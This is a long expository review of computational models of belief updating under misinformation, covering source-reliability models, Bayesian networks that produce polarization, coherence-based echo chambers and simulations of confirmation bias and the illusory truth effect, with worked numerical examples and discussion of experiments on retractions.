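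The other model in their comparison comes from the philosopher Erik Olsson. His agent holds a probability distribution over how often the source tells the truth, from never to always. If the average of that distribution is 0.85, a report still moves belief from 0.30 to 0.71. The report also lowers the source's credibility, by an amount that depends on how firmly the agent held its opinion of the source. With a beta distribution, the average falls to 0.84 if that opinion carries as much weight as ten earlier reports, but to 0.80 if it carries the weight of only two. The Bovens–Hartmann model can't represent that difference because it uses a single number for the source's credibility.

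Olsson's agent can also treat a source's reports as evidence for the opposite, which happens once the average falls below 0.5. A denial from such a source makes the agent more confident in the claim, which is a backfire effect. In the basic Bovens–Hartmann model, the worst source has no effect. Whether a simulated correction can backfire therefore depends partly on which model the programmer chose.

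Both models mishandle repetition when the agent takes a common shortcut. Suppose the first source blames gas cylinders a second time. A full calculation from both reports together gives a belief of 0.82. With the shortcut, which Merdes and colleagues describe as the usual practice in network simulations with Olsson's model, the agent applies the formula again, starting from its updated belief and updated reliability. In the Bovens–Hartmann model this gives 0.90. The shortcut ignores the link that the first report creates between uncertainty about the claim and uncertainty about the source. After that report, the claim can be false only if the source is unreliable, in which case the source has a 50% chance of repeating itself. The shortcut uses 21% instead, so the repetition counts as stronger evidence than it is. The shortcut also makes the result depend on the order of the reports, which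 the full calculation does not.

The full calculation also treats a reliable source as always right, so any source that contradicts itself must be unreliable, and the agent's belief returns to where it began. A newspaper that corrected its own mistake would lose all its credibility. (When the contradiction comes from someone else, both sources fall under suspicion, and participants in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* did mark down both.) The shortcut avoids this problem because the agent never considers the two reports together. Merdes and colleagues also doubt that real people could remember every past report and recalculate from scratch, so the shortcut may be more realistic despite being less correct.

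### Learning which sources lie or slant

In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) tested how well people learn how credible a source is when they get some feedback about the truth. Participants played citizens of an alien planet choosing between a blue policy and a green policy, one of which was randomly set as better in each round. After seeing how many of a news station's five experts endorsed blue, participants chose a policy and rated their confidence. They then learned the right answer in one version of the task and got only a noisy clue to it in the other.

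There were four kinds of station. The participants knew that stations might differ in quality or have a bias, but not which kinds they would meet. The last two columns of the table show the results of applying Bayes' theorem for someone who already knows what the station is like.

| Station | Each expert endorses blue if blue is better | Each expert endorses blue if green is better | Chance that blue is better after 3 of 5 endorse it | Chance that blue is better after 4 of 5 endorse it |
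|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 75% | 25% | 75% | 96% |
| Random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposite | 25% | 75% | 25% | 4% |
| Blue-biased | 90% | 50% | 19% | 68% |

Weak support from a partisan outlet can be evidence against the side it favors. Almost all of the biased station's experts endorse blue when blue deserves it, so if only three out of five do, that is a bad sign for blue.

For a single endorsement, the Bovens–Hartmann model can represent three of these stations. The helpful one has *r* = 0.5 and *a* = 0.5, the random one has *r* = 0, and the biased one has *r* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.83. The opposite station would need a reliability of *r* = –0.5, which isn't a valid probability, so modellers who want agents to recognise liars need a model like Olsson's.

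Participants learned to tell the stations apart and responded to them broadly as a Bayesian learner would. Their explicit trust ratings reflected this learning. They initially assumed that a station was helpful and had to learn otherwise. They still learned when they had only noisy clues, but they struggled to detect slant. This is understandable, since a slanted station is often right, and working out that it's right mainly about blue requires knowing which policy was better each time.

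Schulz and colleagues describe the agreement with Bayesian models as partial. They fitted their model to participants with nine adjustable parameters, including the initial level of trust, a tendency to learn faster in one direction and a rate of forgetting. The results support a model that includes these human quirks rather than the textbook Bayesian formula. The study also used an invented planet to exclude political loyalties and prior knowledge, but someone deciding whether to believe a rumour about vaccines has plenty of both and rarely learns the right answer afterwards.

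*Disinformation elicits learning biases* compares models of a different learning task, in which people choose repeatedly between options and receive feedback from sources of varying credibility. Feedback from more credible sources had more influence on whether participants repeated a choice. A model that gave every source the same weight could not reproduce this. A simulation should therefore weight sources differently, even if each source's weight stays fixed.

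### Trustworthy retractors and expert retractors

Research on retractions suggests that a source's trustworthiness matters more than its expertise, though the evidence is weaker than people sometimes suggest. In a 2013 study by Guillory and Geraci, readers learned that a politician had taken a bribe and then read a retraction. The retraction worked better when it came from a trustworthy source, but the source's expertise made no difference. Ecker and Antonio find the study's idea of expertise peculiar. One "expert" was the accused politician, who knew whether he had taken a bribe but had an obvious reason to deny it.

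Their own first experiment varied the two qualities separately. Fifty-three students read news stories such as one about dead fish in a river, in which an early sentence blamed a mining company and a later one, from a named source, said there had been no contamination from mining. After a ten-minute distraction, they answered questions about each story. Ecker and Antonio combined the answers into a score from 0 to 10 for reliance on the original claim. Without a retraction, the score was 5.31. With one, it depended on the retractor:

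| Retractor | Low expertise | High expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Low trustworthiness | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| High trustworthiness | 4.37 | 4.33 |

Retractions from untrustworthy sources had almost no effect on the score, while those from trustworthy sources lowered it by about one point, whether or not the sources were experts. Participants' ratings of the high- and low-expertise sources differed by 1.1 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.9 for trustworthiness, so a weak manipulation of expertise doesn't explain why only trustworthiness had an effect.

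Multiplying trustworthiness by expertise to calculate a source's reliability doesn't fully reproduce this result. An untrustworthy expert would be useless, as in the experiment, but a trustworthy expert would be clearly more effective than a trustworthy amateur, which didn't happen. Ecker and Antonio suggest that readers may have worried less about mistakes than about cover-ups, and so looked for honesty in whoever issued the retraction. Susmann and Wegener (2022) offer another possible explanation in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*. Earlier experiments mostly used experts with a vested interest in the retraction, which could have hidden the benefit of their expertise.

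The advantage of trustworthy retractors didn't appear in Ecker and Antonio's second experiment, with 68 students. This experiment added a baseline of stories without the original claim, which scored 3.13. Scores were 4.93 with the claim alone, 5.88 after a retraction from an untrustworthy source and 5.24 after one from a trustworthy source. Neither retraction reduced reliance on the claim, and the two did not differ significantly. Participants had rated the credibility of every message as they read, which Ecker and Antonio think may have made them unusually sceptical. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. *Vaccination against misinformation* also found trustworthy retractors no more effective than expert ones and suggests that readers may not have paid attention to who was speaking.

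Believing the retraction wasn't enough to undo the claim either. In the second experiment, 23 students gave the trustworthy retraction the highest credibility rating, yet their average score was 4.83, well above the baseline. A simulation in which a fully credible retraction always restores the agent's original belief can't reproduce this result.

### The informant's credibility matters too

In *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, Schaper and Bayen (2025) varied the credibility of both the informant and the retractor in two experiments with 151 and 146 participants. Each source was either a professional journalist with a record of accurate reporting or a blogger who had previously got something wrong or misled readers. The descriptions varied expertise and trustworthiness together, so these experiments can't show which of the two mattered.

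Hey and colleagues varied the credibility of both the informant and the retractor within the same story, which allows a cleaner comparison than one between different studies. A more credible informant increased continued influence, and a more credible retractor reduced it about as strongly. Neither effect depended on the other source's credibility. When the informant was the more credible of the two, participants relied on the claim much more than a control group that had seen neither message (*d* above 0.82). When the retractor was more credible, they showed no continued influence. Ecker and Antonio report that Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis, in contrast, found that the informant's credibility mattered but the retractor's did not.

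The findings support giving agents a separate reliability for each source and applying it to that source's own message. They may also count slightly against weighted averaging, which gives the last speaker more influence. For example, suppose an agent starts with a belief of 0.30 and gives a credible source a weight of 0.6 and a less credible one a weight of 0.3. On average, changing the retractor's credibility shifts the agent's final belief by 0.18, while changing the informant's shifts it by 0.12. With Bayes' theorem and opposite likelihood ratios of matching strength, the two shifts are equal. However, a modeller could choose averaging weights that also make them equal, and two experiments can't establish that the effects are exactly equal in people.

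The model should also represent attention. In a later experiment by Hey and colleagues, credibility had no effect on continued influence when readers learned it only after they had read the statements. An agent that knows every speaker's record before each message will probably respond to credibility more consistently than people scrolling through a feed.

One result from 2025 doesn't fit even with those additions. In the second experiment, participants also showed continued influence when the informant and retractor were equally credible (*d* above 0.51). For the Bayesian agent, a claim and a retraction of equal strength cancel out, however credible it considers the two speakers.

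## Prior knowledge: what agents bring to a false claim

Modellers use "prior knowledge" to mean three things. It can be a starting probability, such as the 30% chance an agent gives to gas cylinders before anyone mentions them. It can also be a set of background beliefs linked to the claim, such as whether the police tell the truth. Or it can be a coherence test, where the agent rejects any message that would make its beliefs fit together less well.

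A Bayesian agent's starting probability is a single number that affects how far a message moves its belief but not in which direction. The gas-cylinder claim that took an agent from 0.30 to 0.71 takes an agent at 0.01 only to 0.05 and an agent at 0.95 only to 0.99. An equally strong retraction still returns each agent to its starting probability. People's starting views seem to have a similar effect on how far their beliefs move. In *Contested science*, most participants started out neutral about nanotechnology and formed a view from the evidence, whereas most had strong views on climate change and few of those changed. But a starting probability can't explain why a claim would still influence people after a retraction, or why a retraction would make anyone *more* convinced of the claim.

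### One message, two directions

Background beliefs can explain the second of these. The usual tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables with probabilities attached, from which a modeller can calculate the effect of new evidence on every variable. Suppose the police deny that gas cylinders caused the warehouse fire. How likely they were to do so depends on whether the cylinders did cause it and on whether the police are covering up for the owner:

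| | Chance of a denial if cylinders caused the fire | Chance of a denial if something else did |
|---|---|---|
| Honest police | 10% | 80% |
| Police covering up | 90% | 30% |

Two agents accept all four figures. Both have heard the claim and believe it at 0.71. Their only difference is that the trusting agent gives a cover-up a 10% chance and the suspicious agent gives it 80%. Neither makes a mistake, but a denial moves their beliefs in opposite directions. For the trusting agent, the chance of a denial is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.18 if cylinders were to blame and 0.75 if they weren't. The likelihood ratio is 0.24, and belief falls to 0.37. For the suspicious agent, the two chances are 0.74 and 0.40, the ratio is 1.85, and belief rises to 0.82.

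Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when two people can update in opposite directions on the same message. They assumed that both people agree on the network and its conditional probabilities, and differ only in their priors for variables that have no arrows leading into them. Opposite updating is then possible only if some background variable affects the message by a route that bypasses the claim, because otherwise both people must agree on whether the message supports the claim. A cover-up is such a variable, because it changes what the police say regardless of what caused the fire.

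Such a route isn't enough. When Jern and colleagues filled in suitable networks with random probabilities, the more convinced agent became more convinced and the less convinced agent less so in only 5 to 12% of trials. In the warehouse example, the agent also has to think that dishonest police are more likely to issue a denial when the claim is true. If dishonest police issued a denial 90% of the time whatever the cause, their denial would be no evidence about the cause, like an unreliable source's report in the Bovens–Hartmann model. With the figures in the table, the agent also has to think a cover-up is at least 54% likely.

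The suspicious agent also can't expect in advance that the police's response will make it more convinced. If the police had stayed silent, its belief would have dropped from 0.71 to 0.51. Its possible beliefs after a denial and after silence average 0.71 when weighted by how likely it thinks each outcome is. Someone who would take both responses as proof of a cover-up is therefore not reasoning like this agent. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that this constraint makes *predictable* polarization irrational under standard Bayesian assumptions, whatever people's background beliefs. Dorst thinks such polarization can be rational, but gives up those assumptions to show it.

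Jern and colleagues apply their analysis to a 1975 experiment by Batson, in which people read that church leaders had concealed evidence against the divinity of Jesus. Committed Christians became more certain of their faith, while less religious participants became less certain. In the network Jern and colleagues propose, people with a Christian worldview expect true believers to face such challenges. With their illustrative probabilities, the believer's confidence rises from 0.82 to 0.87 and the sceptic's falls from 0.18 to 0.14. They offer this only as an explanation the data can't rule out, since nobody measured what Batson's participants expected.

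In their own experiment, the researchers supplied the priors by showing 417 people a chart of how common four diseases were, two from each of two classes. They asked which class a patient's disease belonged to, then showed participants two contradictory test results. In one condition, the result that went against the likelier class named a rare disease, so it was probably an error and participants should have become more confident in their first answer. After a reminder that the tests couldn't both be right, 43% became more confident, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named only the class. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less confident. People moved towards the Bayesian answer on average, but many didn't follow it.

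### Trust in climate scientists

In 2016, John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky fitted a network of this kind to survey data from 325 Americans and 400 Australians, some of whom had read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In the network, a person's support for free markets affects both their acceptance of human-caused warming and their trust in climate scientists. Acceptance and trust together determine how likely the person thinks it is that a scientific consensus exists.

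The consensus message raised acceptance of human-caused warming among Australians, most of all among free-market supporters. In the US, strong free-market supporters who saw the message accepted human-caused warming less than those who didn't. In the fitted network, this difference comes from what people expect of scientists. If warming isn't human-caused and the scientists aren't trustworthy, the probability of a consensus is 84% in the American network and 48% in the Australian one. A distrustful American therefore expects a hoax or groupthink to produce agreement among scientists. With the fitted figures, the message lowers acceptance of human-caused warming from 0.18 to 0.08 in an agent fully committed to free markets, and lowers its trust in the scientists from 0.28 to 0.07. In an agent halfway along the free-market scale, acceptance rises slightly, from 0.59 to 0.61.

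This account neatly explains a rather fragile result. The test of whether worldview altered the message's effect differently in the two countries gave *p* = .042 for how much warming people attributed to humans and *p* = .060 for acceptance. The survey also had no question about whether scientists would agree on a falsehood, so Cook and Lewandowsky inferred the 84% from the same answers it is supposed to explain.

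Background beliefs can also stop agents from learning without polarizing them. *Learning in a Post-Truth World* gives an example in which agents know that a quarter of all messages are misinformation, but not which side it favours. The remaining messages point to the truth 60% of the time. Suppose 54% of all messages favour the left-leaning answer. Agents would see this if the left were correct and 64% of the misinformation favoured the right, or if the right were correct and only 4% of the misinformation favoured it. Agents that consider every split of the misinformation equally likely can't tell these situations apart, however many messages they read, so they keep their initial beliefs. Agents that take every message at face value and average their opinions get the right answer. The example depends on agents having no idea how the misinformation is distributed. An agent that found the 4%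 figure implausible would learn something from the messages.

### Agents that accept only what fits

The agent uses a coherence test to decide whether to update at all. Philosophers have proposed several measures of coherence, or how well a set of propositions fits together. Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the propositions are true by what that probability would be if they were independent. The Olsson–Glass measure divides the probability that all are true by the probability that at least one is true. Hartmann and Trpin divide the Olsson–Glass score by what that score would be if the propositions were independent.

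Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 0.70 to gas cylinders, 0.70 to explosions during the fire and 0.65 to both. The Shogenji score is 0.65/0.49, or 1.33, and the Olsson–Glass score is 0.65/0.75, or 0.87. Accepting the retraction would cut the probability of cylinders to 0.20. The most probable combination would then be explosions without cylinders, at 0.52, with lower scores of 0.93 and 0.53. The Hartmann–Trpin score would also fall. The agent therefore rejects the retraction and stays at 0.70, so the claim keeps its entire effect. A partial correction could appear only in a group's average, as with bounded confidence at a narrow threshold.

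In *Coherentist Echo Chambers* (2025), Justin and Trpin simulated groups of ten agents learning how clouds, rain, a sprinkler and wet grass are related. The agents know which variables affect which, but not the probabilities. In each round they collect 100 observations, share them with their neighbours and re-estimate the probabilities. Two, five or eight of the agents also apply a coherence test, accepting the new estimate only if its most likely state of the world is at least as coherent as that of the old one. All the agents start with the beliefs of a misleading source, which also supplies all the data at first. The source's share of the data falls by one percentage point a round, so all the data are accurate from round 100 until the simulation ends at round 300.

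Ordinary agents reliably learned the truth. The coherence-testing agents, on average, hardly changed their beliefs after round 100. Justin and Trpin call this an echo chamber, a term they take from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen. He distinguishes echo chambers, where outside sources are discredited, from bubbles, where people never hear from those sources. The term fits these agents only loosely, because they test the data without considering who supplied it.

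The agents get stuck under all three coherence measures, but how far from the truth depends on the measure. Averaged over group types, their final distance from the truth (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, where zero is perfect) was 0.60 with the Olsson–Glass measure, 0.61 with Hartmann–Trpin and 0.43 with Shogenji. This agreement wasn't inevitable, because the measures can rank the same pairs of propositions differently. Two propositions that are each 90% likely, and 85% likely to be true together, score 1.05 on Shogenji's measure and 0.89 on Olsson–Glass. Two that are each 20% likely, and 10% likely to be true together, score 2.5 and 0.33. An agent considering a move from the first pair to the second would accept it under Shogenji's measure and reject it under Olsson–Glass. Justin and Trpin reduced the scope for such conflicts by using only misleading sources that were more coherent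 than the truth on all three measures.

That premise probably matters more than the measure. Justin and Trpin defend it on the grounds that conspiracy theories often explain events more simply than the evidence does, and they say a less coherent falsehood still needs to be tried. *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, by Trpin and Justin, comes closest, with a misleading source that was less coherent than the truth. The coherence test did only slight harm, adding at most 0.14 to the distance from the truth after 50 rounds, and almost none if agents started with accurate beliefs. It often helped against random errors, reducing the distance by 0.59 with 30% noise and accurate starting beliefs. The three measures again gave similar results. But at least 70% of the data were accurate from the start, so these results don't clearly show whether a less coherent falsehood could trap agents.

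### Whether knowledge protects people

All these agents consult what they know every time a message arrives, but people don't always do so. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Fazio, Brashier and colleagues had participants rate the truth of statements, including the false claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots. Having read a false statement before made it seem truer, even to people who showed on a later test that they knew the right answer. A model in which people check their knowledge only when a statement doesn't feel familiar fitted the ratings better than one in which they check it first. A simulated agent that gives the sari claim a probability of 0.01 would never make this error unless the modeller also gave it some chance of failing to check what it knows.

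Knowledge supplied just before a false claim may offer more protection. *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* tested warnings that explained a misleading argumentative technique before people encountered it. In its second experiment, participants estimated the scientific consensus on climate change at 54.5% with no intervention, 44.5% after misinformation alone and 51.6% after a warning followed by the misinformation. The overall protective effect was not statistically significant (*p* = .069), though it varied with participants' support for free markets.

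The evidence on worldview and correction is mixed. Ecker and Ang (2019) found that Australian students' political attitudes influenced how well retractions of political misinformation worked, particularly among conservatives. Ecker and colleagues (2020) then tested 429 supporters of the two main US parties, who read that politicians from one party were more likely to embezzle money. Partisanship affected how much participants relied on the claim overall, but retractions worked equally well for both parties' supporters and none backfired. This looks more like a difference in starting probability than the opposite updating in the warehouse network. It also gives little support to the idea that people respond to retractions through motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome.

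Later research on scientific consensus also goes against the American result that Cook and Lewandowsky modelled. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* had more than 10,000 participants and found that consensus messages didn't polarize them. The messages were most effective among people who had underestimated the consensus, including those who distrusted climate scientists or leaned right. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination* reported an experiment in which a consensus message raised estimates of scientific agreement by about 10 percentage points. The size of the change depended on trust in scientists and prior beliefs, but ideology had no detectable effect. Opposite updating is possible for a Bayesian agent, but a simulation in which it happens routinely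 would be a poor model of how people respond to these messages.

### Can a prior explain anything?

An obvious objection is that a modeller who can choose an agent's priors can fit almost any result. In the warehouse network, raising the prior probability of a cover-up from zero to one raises the belief after the denial from 0.23 to 0.88, with everything else fixed. Theory doesn't narrow the choice much, since Trpin and Justin (2025) acknowledge in *Coherence and Reflective Luck* that there is no general procedure for setting priors rationally. The data may not narrow it either. In *The Effect of Information Provision on Public Consensus about Climate Change*, people learned of the consensus but didn't become more supportive of climate policy, a result consistent with strong priors, partisan bias, selective attention and discounting of the information.

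One reply is that researchers can ask participants for their priors before showing them the message, as a 2025 experiment with a bribery story did. The model must then predict each person's final belief, and the prediction can be wrong. Survey answers can similarly supply the belief profiles of language-model agents. But testing a network requires more than a starting probability for the claim. The warehouse network also needs a probability for the cover-up and the four probabilities of a denial, and if the modeller fits those afterwards, they keep most of their freedom to make the model match the results. Cook and Lewandowsky measured participants' worldview, trust and acceptance, but still estimated eight conditional probabilities from the responses.

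Asking participants for all of these numbers has drawbacks. Many people have probably never considered how likely a dishonest police force is to deny a false rumour, so they may make up an answer on the spot. The questions may also change how they read the retraction, as Ecker and Antonio suspected their credibility ratings had done. Researchers could ask a separate group instead, but they would then have only average priors, which can't show whether the suspicious individuals are the ones who became more convinced. A simpler check is to ask suspicious participants what they would have concluded if the police had said nothing. If they would also have become more convinced in that case, no choice of priors can make their reasoning Bayesian.

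## Cognitive biases: departures from even-handed updating

A bias in a model is always a departure from some stated standard. An agent that grows more convinced of a cover-up whether the police deny a rumour or stay silent breaks a rule of Bayesian updating, so it seems fair to call it biased by that standard. But Pilgrim, Sanborn and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confirmation bias emerges from an approximation to Bayesian reasoning* that the same behaviour can be irrational under one model of updating and rational under another. For example, if the standard is Bayes' theorem with every source treated alike, anyone who gives a known liar less weight is biased, but the same person is reasoning correctly once the model includes the source's reliability.

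A bias can also enter at several points. The agent whose belief in the gas cylinders is 0.71 after hearing the claim will still be at 0.71 the next day if it never opens the article containing the retraction, reads the retraction but rejects it, accepts it but gives it no weight, or forgets it. The final belief is the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ, since a better-written retraction doesn't help an agent that never opens the article. Bounded confidence places the bias at the point of acceptance. A model by Gerber and Green, described by Pilgrim and colleagues, places it in the weighting, so that a politician's supporters discount evidence of his corruption by a fixed factor. An agent that reads only congenial outlets may end up badly misled even if it processes every article correctly.

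### What each bias does to the same retraction

Confirmation bias, motivated reasoning and the illusory truth effect (the tendency for repeated statements to seem truer) can all keep a false belief alive, so they are easy to confuse. Their effects differ when a person believes something he would rather not. Suppose the warehouse owner will lose his insurance payout if gas cylinders caused the fire. He has heard the claim that they did and gives it a probability of 0.71. The police then announce that the cylinders did not cause the fire, a message with a likelihood ratio of 1/5.67.

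| Owner's rule | What happens to the retraction | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' theorem | It counts in full | 0.30 |
| Confirmation bias | It contradicts his belief, so its ratio weakens to 1/2 | 0.55 |
| Motivated reasoning | It is welcome, so he adds an imaginary second signal with a ratio of 1/2 | 0.18 |
| Illusory truth | It mentions the cylinders again, and the familiarity multiplies his odds by 1.5 | 0.39 |

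The sizes of these distortions are invented, but their directions follow from the definitions. If the owner had started at 0.30, confirmation bias would no longer weaken the retraction. If he stood to win a lawsuit against the gas supplier, motivated reasoning would weaken the retraction instead of strengthening it. Neither change would affect the illusory truth effect, which depends on how often he has encountered the claim. In politics, people mostly believe what they would like to be true, so confirmation bias and motivated reasoning usually predict the same thing.

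Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, writes motivated reasoning as an extra term in Bayes' theorem. For the owner's belief, the formula becomes

new log odds = old log odds + log likelihood ratio + *φ* × motive

The motive is how much more he wants the claim to be true than false, and *φ* is how strongly such wishes influence his beliefs. When *φ* is zero, the model reduces to Bayes' theorem.

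### Sobkowicz's filters

Sobkowicz (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics Model Based on Cognitive Biases of Complex Agents*, compared confirmation bias with politically motivated reasoning, in which people process evidence so as to stay in good standing with their group. Each of his agents holds a belief distribution, a curve showing how plausible it finds every position from –1 to 1. A message is also a curve. The agent multiplies the two together with a third curve, the filter, and rescales the result:

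new belief ∝ old belief × message × [*f* × filter + (1 – *f*) × flat curve]

The filter is the agent's own current belief for confirmation bias, and the average belief of the agent's group for politically motivated reasoning. The strength *f* ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 gives ordinary Bayesian updating.

A version with only two positions, true and false, shows how the filters work. Suppose an agent gives the gas-cylinder claim a probability of 0.30 and then hears a message supporting it with a likelihood ratio of 5.67. Without a filter, the agent's belief rises to 0.71. With confirmation bias at full strength, it rises only to 0.51, because the agent's prior odds are counted twice. Even an empty message would lower the belief from 0.30 to 0.16, since the agent treats its own opinion as new evidence. With the group filter, the belief rises to 0.96 if the group's average is 0.90, but falls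 to 0.21 if the average is 0.10, even though the message supports the claim.

The full simulation has three groups of 1,000 agents, which Sobkowicz calls leftists, centrists and rightists, though the names refer only to positions on the scale. The leftists start with average beliefs between –1 and –0.5, and the rightists between 0.5 and 1. A single source repeatedly sends the same broadly truthful message, centred on 0.6, and each agent has a 30% chance of processing it at each step. With no filter, all agents end up at about 0.6, although leftists who start out very certain keep their beliefs for a while and then switch almost instantly.

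Full-strength confirmation bias keeps all three groups roughly where they started, and individual beliefs become fixed in fewer than ten steps. Weakening the filter lets the leftists move part of the way, but the groups get close to agreement only when *f* is about 0.02 or less. Even a small bias keeps the groups from agreeing because each message narrows the agent's belief, which in turn narrows the filter for the next message.

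Politically motivated reasoning instead has a tipping point. When *f* is above about 0.43, the leftists hardly move. Just below that value, their average jumps towards the truth and they become centrists. Early in the run, the leftists split into a cluster near –0.5 and a partly convinced cluster near 0.1. If the convinced cluster is large enough, it shifts the group average, which makes the truthful message more acceptable to the rest. If it is too small, the group pulls the convinced members back. When *f* is below about 0.1, all three groups converge on the truth, so a weak group filter does less damage than an equally weak confirmation bias.

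Forgetting helps agents reach the truth. In another version of the model, an agent that ignores a message also loses some certainty, so its belief curve widens again around the same average. Even with full-strength confirmation bias, leftists who lost enough certainty this way reached the truth within a few hundred steps. With moderate forgetting, the tipping point also disappeared, and the leftists' final average changed smoothly with the strength of the group filter.

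Sobkowicz calls the model a proof of concept and didn't fit it to data. The 0.43 figure applies only to these agents and settings. It also depends on leftists still counting the converts as members, though he thinks a real group might disown them and split. The bigger gap for misinformation research is that no agent encounters a false claim or a retraction. The filter that keeps leftists from learning the truth would presumably also protect rightists, who start near the truth, from being misled.

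### Learning from sources that are known to lie

Sobkowicz's agents are biased by design. *Disinformation elicits learning biases* tested for biases in people, under conditions where an ideal learner's response is easy to calculate. In the main experiment, 204 participants chose repeatedly between two lotteries, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the other 25%. They never saw the result directly. Instead, one of three computerised informants reported whether they had won. The informants told the truth 100%, 75% and 50% of the time, respectively. Participants learned these rates in advance and took a quiz on them. Their bonus depended on the real outcomes, so they had nothing to gain by acting on reports they didn't believe.

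Reports from a source that lies half the time have a likelihood ratio of 1, so they carry no information. Participants were nonetheless about 5 percentage points more likely to repeat a choice after good news from this source than after bad news. In the fitted learning model, its reports counted about a sixth as much as those of the truthful source, and half as much as those of the source that was right 75% of the time.

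The 104 participants in the earlier experiment showed no learning from the 50% source. They considered one pair of lotteries at a time, whereas participants in the main experiment had to keep track of three, which may have made it harder for them to filter out useless reports. Some may also not have realized that a source that lies half the time is worthless, since the instructions didn't say so.

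How biased people appear here also depends on the standard used for comparison. A flexible learning model fitted 71% of participants better than a Bayesian model that used the stated lying rates. But when the researchers let the Bayesian model estimate how credible each participant thought the two lying sources were, the flexible model fitted better for only 54%, close to an even split. Some of the apparent bias could therefore be sensible updating based on mistaken beliefs about how often the sources lied.

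That explanation doesn't work for the response to flattering reports. Good news told participants that they had chosen well, and they learned more from it than from bad news. The table shows how strongly each kind of report changed later choices, in log odds:

| How often the source tells the truth | Effect of good news | Effect of bad news |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.61 | –0.03 |
| 75% | 0.85 | 0.14 |
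| 100% | 1.83 | 1.25 |

Bad news from either lying source had no detectable effect. Both Bayesian models instead predicted more learning from bad news than from good news. The researchers had expected unreliable sources to make the bias worse, because people can dismiss an unwelcome report as a lie. The evidence for this is mixed, since the gap between learning from good and bad news was about the same size for all three sources and was larger for the lying ones only as a share of total learning. Habit may also contribute to the pattern, because someone who tends to repeat choices regardless of feedback will seem to learn from good news. Simulated agents with such a habit showed a similar but weaker pattern.

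The task also can't separate confirmation bias from motivated reasoning, because a report of a win is both welcome and consistent with the participant's own choice. In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz simulated agents on a similar task and found that confirmatory updating could earn more reward than unbiased updating.

### Repetition as evidence

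The illusory truth effect, in which repeated statements seem truer, does not require people to want a statement to be true or to have a prior opinion about it. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at *g* = 0.37, after correcting for signs that small studies had inflated the average. (Hedges' *g* is nearly the same measure as Cohen's *d*.) The usual explanation is that people find a familiar statement easier to process and take that ease as a sign of truth.

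*Behavioral Outcomes of Human Cognitive Security within an Integrative Modeling Framework* (Allred, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) produces the effect without modelling ease. Its simulated reader rates a statement from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful) and starts by treating every rating as equally likely. Each time it encounters the statement, it applies Bayes' theorem with a likelihood that favours the truthful end, because people tend to assume that what they hear is true. The result becomes the prior for the next encounter.

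An invented example shows why the effect levels off. Suppose the likelihoods of the six ratings are in the proportions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 4. The average rating starts at 3.5 and rises to 4.16 after one encounter, 4.52 after two and 4.72 after three. After nine it is 4.98, and it can never pass 5, the rating with the highest likelihood. The reader departs from even-handed updating in two ways, by leaning towards truth and by counting every repetition as new evidence.

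Allred and colleagues report that their model's output closely matched average ratings from Hassan and Barber's *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (2021), with an *R*² of 0.86 and a mean squared error of 0.02. Hassan and Barber ran two experiments, in which 51 and 57 participants read trivia, such as the length of a giraffe's pregnancy, and rated its truth a week later. In the second experiment, the average truth rating was 3.64 for new statements, 4.26 for statements read once, 4.78 for those read nine times and 4.87 for those read 27 times.

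The *R*² makes the match look more impressive than it is. The two experiments supply only eleven averages in total, and many curves that rise quickly and then flatten would fit those well. The averages also hide a lot of variation, since about one participant in six in the first experiment showed no rise in ratings with repetition. In addition, both experiments used only true statements, so the model's best-known result about misinformation has not been tested against misinformation in these data. Hassan and Barber chose true statements partly to avoid leaving people with false beliefs. They cite earlier findings that repetition works equally well on unfamiliar falsehoods, so it is reasonable to assume that the result extends to them.

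Ye and colleagues found that the effect of repetition varied with what people were doing when they first met a statement and whether it carried a cue to its truth. A simulation that only counts exposures would miss these differences. A claim repeated inside a clearly labelled correction probably shouldn't count as much as the same claim repeated on its own.

### Distrusting a source because it disagrees

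In the earlier Bovens–Hartmann example, an agent that was 90% sure of the claim about the gas cylinders lowered its estimate of a fact-checker's reliability from 0.70 to 0.32 because the fact-checker denied it. Even if the agent had good reason to be sure, having seen the delivery note and the burst cylinders, it would still have marked down a source for disagreeing with it, which is roughly what people mean by a closed mind.

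This is arguably reasonable, because nobody can judge a source without using what they already know. If a living-room thermometer reads 60°C, we conclude that it is probably broken only because of our prior beliefs about living rooms. Pilgrim and colleagues trace a formal version of the argument to Koehler, in whose 1993 model a rational agent judges evidence more harshly when it conflicts with a prior belief.

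Lord, Ross and Lepper's 1979 experiment is a classic demonstration of biased assimilation. They agreed that people should interpret new evidence in the light of what they know. But they considered their participants biased because the participants discounted evidence on the basis of a belief and then used that same evidence to support the belief, which counted the belief twice.

An agent that uses its belief once lowers that belief from 0.90 to 0.61 after the denial. An agent that first cuts its estimate of the fact-checker's reliability to 0.32, and then uses that figure to weigh the same denial, lowers its belief only to 0.82. Both agents give the fact-checker the same rating afterwards, so asking people how much they trust a source can't show which way they updated. Many experiments on political reasoning have this weakness, according to *Bayesian or biased?*, because they measure people's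 judgments of new information instead of what they believe after receiving it.

What would separate the two is a measurement of belief before the denial, and of both belief and trust after it. In the Bovens–Hartmann model, these must satisfy

new belief = (1 – new reliability) × old belief
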